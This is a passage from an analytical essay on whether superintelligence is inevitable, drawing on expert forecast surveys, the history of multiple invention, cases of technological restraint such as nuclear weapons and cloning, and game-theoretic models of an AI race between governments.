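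Few forecasters consider very rapid acceleration the most likely outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, would happen in two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Even an 8% chance is too high to ignore, though all these estimates are far too low to call such acceleration inevitable.

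Many researchers also doubt that present methods are enough for AGI. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% said a breakthrough was needed, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. A breakthrough could come next year or in fifty years, so these answers justify wide uncertainty about when such machines will arrive, but they are little evidence of whether the machines are possible.

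### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also asks when it will be feasible to automate every occupation. In the 2024 survey the 50% date for this was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task. The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may account for part of it. Quoting only one of the dates gives an incomplete account of the researchers' forecasts.

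The format of the answers also matters. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked either for the year in which an event reaches a given probability or for its probability by a given year. Each person's answers provide only three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a full curve to those points and then combine thousands of curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement.

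The meaning of "AGI" varies even more. Cybernews defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for, and 22.3% of its respondents said that AGI already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much stricter. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, avoids the term in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and instead forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Someone could reasonably believe that AGI already exists by Cybernews's definition, that an automated coder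 is a few years away, and that AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is decades away.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, volunteers in a forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their earlier forecasts of test scores had been about right, but volunteers who follow AI closely are not a representative sample.

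Conditional questions cause a different kind of confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for the date *if* this happens, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often report 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI, but it applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century. Taking the medians at face value, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is

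0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

The Institute had trouble with a similar question in an earlier survey. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-winning novels and outdoes any software engineer. A reader objected that the panelists had estimated how many of their fellow panelists would choose that scenario as the best description of events, not how likely it was. The two can differ widely, since a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

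### How many say "never"

Survey respondents are mostly asked about human-level AI, which is easier to achieve than superintelligence, and even then they see a substantial chance that it won't arrive. If superintelligence were plainly inevitable, we would expect informed people to agree almost unanimously that it will come.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) has the fullest record of people who say machines will never match human ability. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including participants at AGI conferences and some of the most cited authors in AI. Respondents estimated the years in which the chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and they could also answer "never". The paper also reprints a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked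 fifty years of AI.

| Who answered | What would have to happen | Late or never |
|---|---|---|
| 123 people at Dartmouth, 2006 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said after more than 50 years; 41% said never |
| 170 people, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 4.1% said the chance would never reach 50%; 16.5% said it would never reach 90% |
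| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 (Adamczewski) | Machines can do all tasks or occupations | An 80% chance only by 2103 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | A median 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100 |
| 103 researchers, October 2026 (Playtech) | AGI on Cybernews's definition | 3.9% said nobody can achieve it |

"Never" means different things in these rows. At Dartmouth it was a flat denial. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, answering "never" for a 90% chance of human-level AI expressed only doubt, since it meant the respondent would always leave at least a 10% chance of failure. Just two of the 170 answered "never" for a 10% chance, which comes close to saying that such machines will not exist. The surveys also used different definitions and different kinds of people, so the fall from 41% to 3.9% can't be read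 as a measured change of opinion. Still, few researchers now seem to firmly deny that human-level AI will come, though doubt about when is common.

Superintelligence adds another step. Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that human-level machines exist and to estimate the chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow. The median was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Participants at the AGI conferences said 90% for thirty years, but the most cited authors said only 50%. The survey's median date for a 90% chance of human-level machines was 2075. A person who held both median views would give superintelligence about

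0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 68%

by 2105, or slightly more if one counts machines that reach human level after 2075.

Even these figures are too favourable to strict inevitability, because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts' estimates rest on a similar assumption. Respondents therefore had to set aside most of Chalmers's defeaters, including, on a natural reading, a worldwide ban on the research. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be *able* to do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Most of these surveys therefore provide evidence about whether people can build such machines, but almost none about whether people could decide not to.

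## What the history of invention shows

What people did with earlier technologies is a better guide than surveys to whether they could decide not to build superintelligence. Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can is a version of the broader belief that people eventually invent everything that can be invented.

### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made this belief precise in his technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

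The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices. When people gave up airships, they could still cross oceans by air because they had aeroplanes. Bostrom also points out that people can have a capability without using it. That distinction may be hard to maintain for superintelligence, since somebody might have to build and run a design to find out whether it works.

Bostrom expects neglected technologies to arrive anyway because general progress makes them easier. Reading the first human genome took an international project 13 years and almost three billion dollars. A laboratory can now read one in about a day for less than a thousand dollars, thanks to better chemistry and faster computers. Similarly, a ban that only has to stop a few rich governments today might have to stop thousands of small groups in fifty years. But general progress would also help enforce the ban by giving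 inspectors better instruments.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent, well-enforced ban on superintelligence would be an example.

A catastrophe could also stop research. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war, and research of every kind might have stopped for a very long time.

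The conjecture doesn't specify a date, so at most it supports the claim that superintelligence will arrive some day. Bostrom thinks it is compatible with a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution happens elsewhere or much later, or is replaced by a slow trickle of inventions.

### Multiple invention

The usual evidence that inventions are bound to happen is multiple invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, gives several examples in a piece that (Roughly) Daily (2025) excerpts. Alexander Graham Bell filed for a telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray in 1876, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

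*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. It concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Four decades later, the sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 200 examples. He also observed that people had repeatedly and independently arrived at the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

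Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators concentrate on the problem. People who cite him often forget the need for investigators' attention, which depends partly on what funders and governments choose to support.

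Chance alone could also produce many cases in which several people independently invent the same thing. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. Several hands will land on some apples and none on others. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed models of this kind and argued that they fit the historical records.

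Suppose that each possible invention gets μ independent successes on average during some period. If successes occur at random, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k successes:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The chance that nobody makes the invention is P(0) = e^(−μ). For μ = 1 that is about 37%, and for μ = 5 it is under 1%.

| Average successes (μ) | Nobody makes it | One inventor | Two or more | Share of completed inventions with two or more |
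|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

Historians can only list inventions that somebody made. When μ is 1, meaning that possible inventions have one inventor each on average, people miss more than a third of them, yet 42% of the inventions historians can list have more than one inventor. A long list of multiple inventions therefore can't show that everything possible gets invented. Estimating how much people miss requires knowing what share of all inventions had more than one inventor.

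### How often people repeat a discovery

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, gathers estimates of how often people make the same discovery independently. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit nearly all their results in one database, often before publication. Among those results, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

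Clancy then asked what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. He considers even 2–3% a year rather high for a typical idea.

Many more people work on important ideas. The protein group with the most submissions had almost fifty times as many as the median group, and proteins with several discoverers also received more citations. If the chance that someone publishes an idea is 10% each year, the chance that it goes unpublished for twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the major advances in science and technology are fairly robust but the smaller ones are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them.

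Periods of isolation support this picture. During the First World War, scientists on each side largely stopped citing the other side's papers, and their research topics drifted apart. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But the most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or scientists on both sides may have discovered them.

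Bostrom's conjecture depends on neglected ideas becoming easier fast enough to make up for the shrinking number of people working on them. If the annual chance of a discovery never falls below 3%, the probability that nobody has made it is about 5% after a century and 0.2% after two. If the chance instead starts at 5% and halves every decade because people lose interest, the probability that nobody ever makes it is nearly 50%, even if general research continues the whole time.

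Thousands of researchers with enormous budgets are trying to build superintelligence, so if a workable method is within reach, losing any one researcher or company would probably only delay its discovery.

But a ban differs from the loss of one inventor because it affects everyone at once. Suppose a technology would be invented independently five times on average over the next thirty years, which leaves a 0.7% chance that nobody builds it. If governments prevented nine out of ten of those inventions, the average would fall to 0.5 and the chance that nobody builds it would rise to 61%. Multiple invention is therefore good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that collective decisions make no difference.

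### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy, made a widely discussed case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "will only delay the inevitable". They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives ensure that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. They conclude that AI will replace human workers completely. This would not require superintelligence, but the same reasoning would apply to the development of superintelligence.

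They begin with multiple invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Barnett and colleagues also quote Merton's view that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. The chance model contradicts this, because when μ is 1, 58% of completed inventions have a single inventor by chance alone.

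Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Other inventions took far longer. The magazine Asterisk describes a project to map more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. People had water clocks long before glass-blowing began about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europeans already had mechanical clocks. According to a historian whom Potter cites in another piece excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, the components of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining them.

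Those delays contradict any general rule that invention follows quickly. They are less relevant to AI because people are spending billions of dollars to develop it, which was not true of the hourglass.

### What isolated civilisations had in common

Hall and Héroult both drew on the same European chemistry, so their inventions didn't come from separate histories. Barnett and colleagues' next example comes closer to such a comparison. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had lived apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish irrigated their fields, laid out cities in rectangular grids, used currency and had a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies converge on it.

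In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies with the example of the wheel. He points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya also built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute the absence of wheeled vehicles to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without harnessing them to carts.

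The example shows that a society can understand a useful device for centuries without using it for its most obvious purpose, but not that anyone considered carts and rejected them. Drago leaves open whether societies choose their priorities or simply fail to find the best technology. Only deliberate choice would be evidence of restraint, which means deciding to slow a technology, or not to develop or use it, despite incentives to proceed.

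Movable type is a different kind of counterexample, because China did use it. Chinese printers invented it about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg did in Europe. Their script needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters, so the technique spread faster in Europe and had a greater effect there. The effects of a capability can depend heavily on the society that obtains it.

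Drago expects defenders to reply that every society did eventually get the wheel. He considers this unfalsifiable, because one can always say that a missing technology needs more time. He also notes that most societies got such technologies by copying others rather than inventing them independently. The presence of cars in Mexico today, for example, is no evidence of what the Aztecs would have built if Cortés had never arrived.

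### Substitutes and decisive advantages

Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, but argue that this happened because substitutes were available. A country without reactors can burn coal or gas, so it loses little. They think nuclear weapons are the true test, because no conventional weapon is a close substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They infer from this and other cases that people cannot forgo a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

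Drago points out that this is narrower than their opening claim, which covered technology in general. He also disputes their energy example. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time either, but governments and investors funded wind and solar power for decades until they became competitive. Substitutes are partly a product of earlier decisions, so a technology that lacks one today may have one later. Drago wants people to do the same with AI by building systems that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. No one knows whether such systems could keep up with full automation, and Barnett and colleagues expect them to lose because every job would still have to wait for a human.

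Their other historical examples are only weak evidence about attempts to stop a technology before anyone has built it. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from being copied abroad, and the United States gave up its restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case, the government was trying to control who could use a technology that somebody had already invented, and copying a known design is much easier than inventing one.

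Drago argues that the narrower claim is also unfalsifiable, because believers can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and deny that it was decisive if they don't. This is a fair warning, but the claim could be tested by judging a technology's advantages before knowing what happened to it and setting a date by which its arrival would count as inevitable. Barnett and colleagues do neither. They dismiss human cloning as a counterexample partly because it has been feasible for only about one generation, without explaining how many would be enough.

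In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist nevertheless rejects the conclusion. Water tends to flow downhill, but some stays in mountain lakes, and some ice has been frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live in the middle of the modern American economy. Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was probably bound to lose control of the United States, Canada and India, but Canada separated slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

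That criticism applies even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the distant future. They accept that people can delay a technology, so their argument supports at most strict inevitability, not inevitability *within n years*. They urge readers to speed up automation for a separate reason, which is that they expect it to bring cures for disease and great wealth.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

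AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail. Information on the value at stake comes from AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and most of the explanations come from its summary *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*.

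Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost only $1–10 billion a year. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, but their opposition also prevents anyone from finding out whether it is. Social norms can hold back a whole field. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until 2006, when a prestigious scientist who edited a major climate journal defied the norm. Within two years, the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold.

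Nuclear power has spread around the world, but some countries have banned it or made it very expensive. AI Impacts estimates that some of these countries lose $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year as a result. Italy banned nuclear power, and in the United States safety oversight raised construction costs about tenfold. Until around 1970, reactors had become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of total capacity. When countries built fewer of them, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs stayed high. This is a problem for Bostrom's expectation that neglected technologies become easy, because general progress helped reactor designers but didn't replace the experience of building reactors.

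In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. Its list puts the loss at $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives, though its summary gives a more cautious figure of many thousands of lives. No one ran a challenge trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Part of the reason is that people blame the ethics boards that review medical research for approving a trial that harms someone, but rarely for blocking one that would have saved lives. Researchers did not avoid challenge trials entirely, and ran at least 60 for various diseases between 1970 and 2018.

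AI Impacts itself doubts that these cases show strong resistance to temptation, mainly because it isn't clear who could have collected the benefits. A cooler planet would help nearly everyone, but nobody could charge them for it. A drug company would not have sold many more covid vaccines by finishing two months earlier, because demand wasn't changing that fast. The value to society was in the trillions, but any particular decision-maker may have stood to gain only a small fraction of that.

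### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

Barnett and colleagues are right about nuclear weapons. The country that builds them gets much of the benefit, and nobody stopped their invention. The United States built the first bomb during World War II, partly because it feared Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

Later events support them much less. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Many others, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, have the industry and expertise to build them but haven't, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. Treaties and inspections helped limit the spread, and so did American promises to defend allies, which gave those countries a partial substitute for their own nuclear weapons.

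People failed to prevent the creation of nuclear weapons, but only nine states have them, which is evidence that people can limit how many states have a decisive technology. Limiting superintelligence to nine builders would be a great success if the danger came from widespread use, but a failure if a single system could cause a global disaster.

Human cloning is the counterexample Barnett and colleagues find hardest to answer. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese laboratory announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. Many countries ban cloning to produce a baby, and nobody has produced a verified human clone. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage. They are right that the incentive is weak. A government that cloned its best scientists would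 have to wait at least twenty years for the results, and couldn't be sure that the clones would become scientists. Safety is another reason not to clone people, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and developing the method in people would mean harming children.

Cloning shows that people can leave a technology alone for thirty years when almost nobody has much to gain from it. The next table compares the five cases on this condition and three others.

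| Case | Incentive for whoever proceeds | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Uncertain, because the benefits are shared | Cutting emissions, which is slower | Easy at full scale, harder for small tests | Since 1974, but weaker after 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, wind, solar and hydroelectric power | Very easy | Decades in some countries, never worldwide |
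| Challenge trials | Small for companies, large for the public | Ordinary trials, which are slower | Easy, since regulators examine the data | Since 1974, with exceptions |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened state | An ally's protection | Fairly easy, because of large plants and test explosions | Invention never prevented; spread limited for decades |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatments | Hard to spot in a laboratory; easy to check in a child | About thirty years |

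None of these cases involves complete restraint of a technology that offered a large, quick private gain and had no substitute. This is evidence for Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, but it is thin, because there are only a few such technologies and most governments never seriously tried to prevent them.

The ability to detect violations may matter as much as incentives. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly ran the largest programme in history to develop them. Much of the work could pass for ordinary medical research, and the treaty had no inspectors. Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants are far harder to hide.

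### When competition leaves no choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than human choices shape it. A theory called military–economic adaptationism offers a reason why it might be true in some circumstances. It works like natural selection:

1. Different societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves.
2. Some of these make a society richer or militarily stronger.
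3. Rivals have to copy the successful ones, or they lose ground and may be conquered.
4. Over time, the useful technologies spread, whether or not anyone wanted the changes they bring.

This explains why guns and factories spread so widely even though many rulers disliked their effects. It also predicts that restraint can last where a technology brings a society only a small advantage, or where its rivals hold back too, because competition then puts little pressure on it. Italy paid more for electricity after giving up nuclear power, but this did not lead any neighbour to invade. The Amish can do without modern machinery because the state around them protects them from conquest.

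How quickly a new technology gives one country an advantage strongly affects how long its rivals have to change their minds about adopting it. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 5% a year with the technology while the other grows by 2% without it. The first would take about 24 years to become twice as large as the second, which gives the rival plenty of time to reconsider. If the first grew by 30% a year instead, it would take less than three years. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to bring very rapid growth, roughly of this kind, but no country has ever sustained 30% growth for long from a new technology, so there is no direct historical test of how governments would respond.

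Determinism also holds better on a large scale. Over several centuries and across many competing states, selection has time to remove societies that reject useful technologies, but individual decisions matter much more over a decade in a single country or between a few governments. The intensity of competition also varies, partly with how power is divided among states. Someone can therefore consistently believe that technology shapes history in the long run and that a particular agreement could hold for thirty years.

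Selection also acts only on technologies that already exist, so before a technology is invented, the pressure to build it comes from what people expect it to do. The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared a German bomb, although Germany never came close to making one. If governments doubt that a technology will work, or expect it to harm whoever builds it, competition gives them less reason to pursue it.

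AI Impacts thinks some of its findings apply to AI, particularly the power of social norms when regulations support them. But it expects companies to profit from AI more directly than anyone could from geoengineering or nuclear power, and a norm against research is harder to establish once many people have built careers in the field. Enforcement would also be harder for AI than for nuclear reactors, because a data centre that trains a dangerous AI system may look much like one that updates a search engine.

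## Whether competition makes superintelligence unavoidable

Many people who fear superintelligence are helping to build it because they expect somebody else to build it if they stop. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes this reasoning in a 2025 article excerpted on Obsolete. He writes that people at AI companies argue that AGI is so useful that someone will build it, and that whoever took their place would be less responsible. He also quotes Sam Altman, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Altman was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

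Competition might lead people to build a superintelligent machine even if they would prefer that nobody built one. Whether this makes superintelligence unavoidable depends on what a builder would gain if everyone else held back. The argument from competition is much better than the one made by effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement that wants faster technological progress. They claim that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable, but that law only forbids certain processes, such as heat flowing by itself from a cold object to a hot one, and it would hold with or without superintelligence.

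### Two games

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of whatever it values. If both build, each gets only 1, because a race leaves little time for safety. A government that holds back while the other builds gets 0. The result depends on what a government gets from building alone, which might be 4 if it gains power and wealth, or 2 if it also risks losing control of its machine.

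| First government's choice | Other government holds back | Other government builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build, if winning is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Build, if winning is also dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If building alone gives 4, a government gets one unit more by building than by holding back, whatever the other government does. The other government reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

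If building alone gives 2, the situation is a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each government now does best by doing whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that the other government holds back. The expected payoffs are:

- hold back: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- build: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is the better choice when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 50%. If building alone is worth w instead, the condition becomes p > 1/(4 − w). At w = 2.9, a government would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. At w = 3 or more, holding back would not be the better choice even if the government were certain of this.

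The value of w depends on how dangerous the machine is. Suppose the machine is worth 4 to its only builder if it stays under control and −6 if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is q, building alone is worth 4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q. When q is 5%, that is 3.5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but when q is 20%, it is 2 and the game is a stag hunt. Two officials who disagree only about q could therefore disagree about whether cooperation is possible.

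Governments act on their own estimates of the danger, which may differ. If one government puts the danger at 5% and the other at 20%, the less worried one will build superintelligence regardless of what the other does. The more worried one can predict this, so it builds too. A campaign that convinced only one of them of the danger would therefore fail unless the two countries could also make an enforceable agreement.

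Borretti answers the argument that China will build superintelligence anyway by saying that if Americans can understand why it would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. If both governments believed this, the payoffs would change again. Suppose a race is worth −1, worse than the 0 from standing aside, and building alone is worth 2. Holding back is then better whatever the other side does, so neither government has to trust the other. Even if a rival's machine would kill everyone, including those who stood aside, holding back would be no worse than joining in. But Borretti gives only a reason why Chinese leaders could reach this conclusion, and no evidence that they have.

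Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder with more players. If one builder is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone, each player has to estimate the chance that all the others hold back. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, that chance is 90% with one rival. With seven rivals deciding independently, it falls to 0.9^7, or about 48%, and building becomes the better choice.

### How to tell which game it is

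A country's actions once it is sure that its rival has stopped are better evidence of which game it is playing than its willingness to sign a treaty. Both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would also sign, because they prefer 3 units each to 1. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious programme to build one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States went on to bomb Japan, which had no nuclear weapons either. American leaders evidently thought that building alone was worthwhile. They had no reason, however, to fear that the bomb would escape their control and act by itself, and a fear of this kind could make AI a stag hunt.

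For AI, the most useful evidence would be officials' private estimates of the chance of losing control, but their conduct is easier to observe. A leading country that thinks winning is dangerous should be willing to give up part of its lead for safety. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Trump's confidence in an American lead makes him freer to approve talks with China. So far his government has talked but not slowed down, which suggests that it does not consider winning very dangerous.

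Inspections can make holding back worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that building alone is worth 4, but inspectors have a probability d of finding a secret project early enough for the other side to catch up, so that both end up with 1. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d,

which is less than the 3 from holding back if d is above one third. Inspectors could miss more than half of all secret projects and still make cheating a bad bet. They do have to find a project in time. If AI could improve itself very rapidly, a secret project might become decisive within weeks, and an annual inspection would be useless.

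### How few can build it

Borretti's main evidence that people can stop superintelligence is that so few of them can build it. He counts two frontier companies in practice, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly. The same researchers keep moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies have adopted the same methods at about the same times. Borretti thinks it would have been much easier to argue that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them. Even North Korea managed to build nuclear weapons, but only the United States and China are in the race for AI.

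Two is an undercount, since Google also trains leading models. Researchers move between the companies, so a regulator has only a small community to watch. Their moves also spread methods quickly, so if one company closed, its staff could continue the work elsewhere. This concentration makes it easier to stop all the companies together, but shutting down only one would achieve little.

The supply of hardware is even more concentrated. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Governments already take advantage of this concentration. The United States announced new restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Afterwards, Trump suggested that exporting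 advanced chips had been "destructive" because it let other countries catch up, as TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports. A government that withholds chips to slow a rival must believe that AI can be slowed. Such controls are imperfect, and American authorities were investigating alleged smuggling of top-end chips that same month, but even imperfect controls can raise a rival's costs.

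Borretti also answers the claim that superintelligence is too profitable to give up, arguing that people would not receive the profits if the machines took control. Rich countries also regularly block profitable things, including nuclear power stations and ordinary houses, so Borretti concludes that "we can absolutely regulate building a god". The comparison with housing is weaker than it sounds, because a town that refuses a block of flats does not fear that a hostile town will dominate everyone else by building one first. Borretti adds that the AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is hard to believe when they can spend hundreds of billions of dollars and their heads have direct access to the president.

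The physicist Anthony Aguirre says that calling AGI inevitable is "a choice masquerading as fate". In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level. He thinks these limits would require less international cooperation than people suppose and would still leave room for an enormous industry. "Roughly the human level" is hard to write into a law because definitions of AGI vary so much. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to check, but lawmakers would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient.

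Lovely argues more generally that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped it before and can do so again. This is true, but it doesn't answer the argument from competition. Both governments in the prisoner's dilemma choose freely and still produce a result neither wants. To change the result, they need some way of choosing together.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door to criticise technological determinism. People decide whether to open the door by inventing something, then whether to walk through it by using the invention. With most technologies, a society that regrets inventing something can still decide not to use it. Building and using superintelligence may be hard to separate, so a society that regrets building it might not be able to make that second decision.

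### What makes slowing hard

A restriction on AI becomes harder to enforce as costs fall. Suppose that the first superintelligence would cost $10 billion to train with today's methods. On the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used, the efficiency of algorithms triples each year. After five years the same training would cost

$10 billion / 3^5 ≈ $41 million,

even if chips became no cheaper. After fourteen years it would cost about $2,000. Nobody should take that last figure literally, since no trend of this kind is likely to last so long. But it shows why a long delay cannot rely only on watching the biggest spenders. Governments would also have to slow the research that makes training cheaper. That may be feasible in part, because much of this research takes place at the companies that the rules would cover and requires large numbers of chips.

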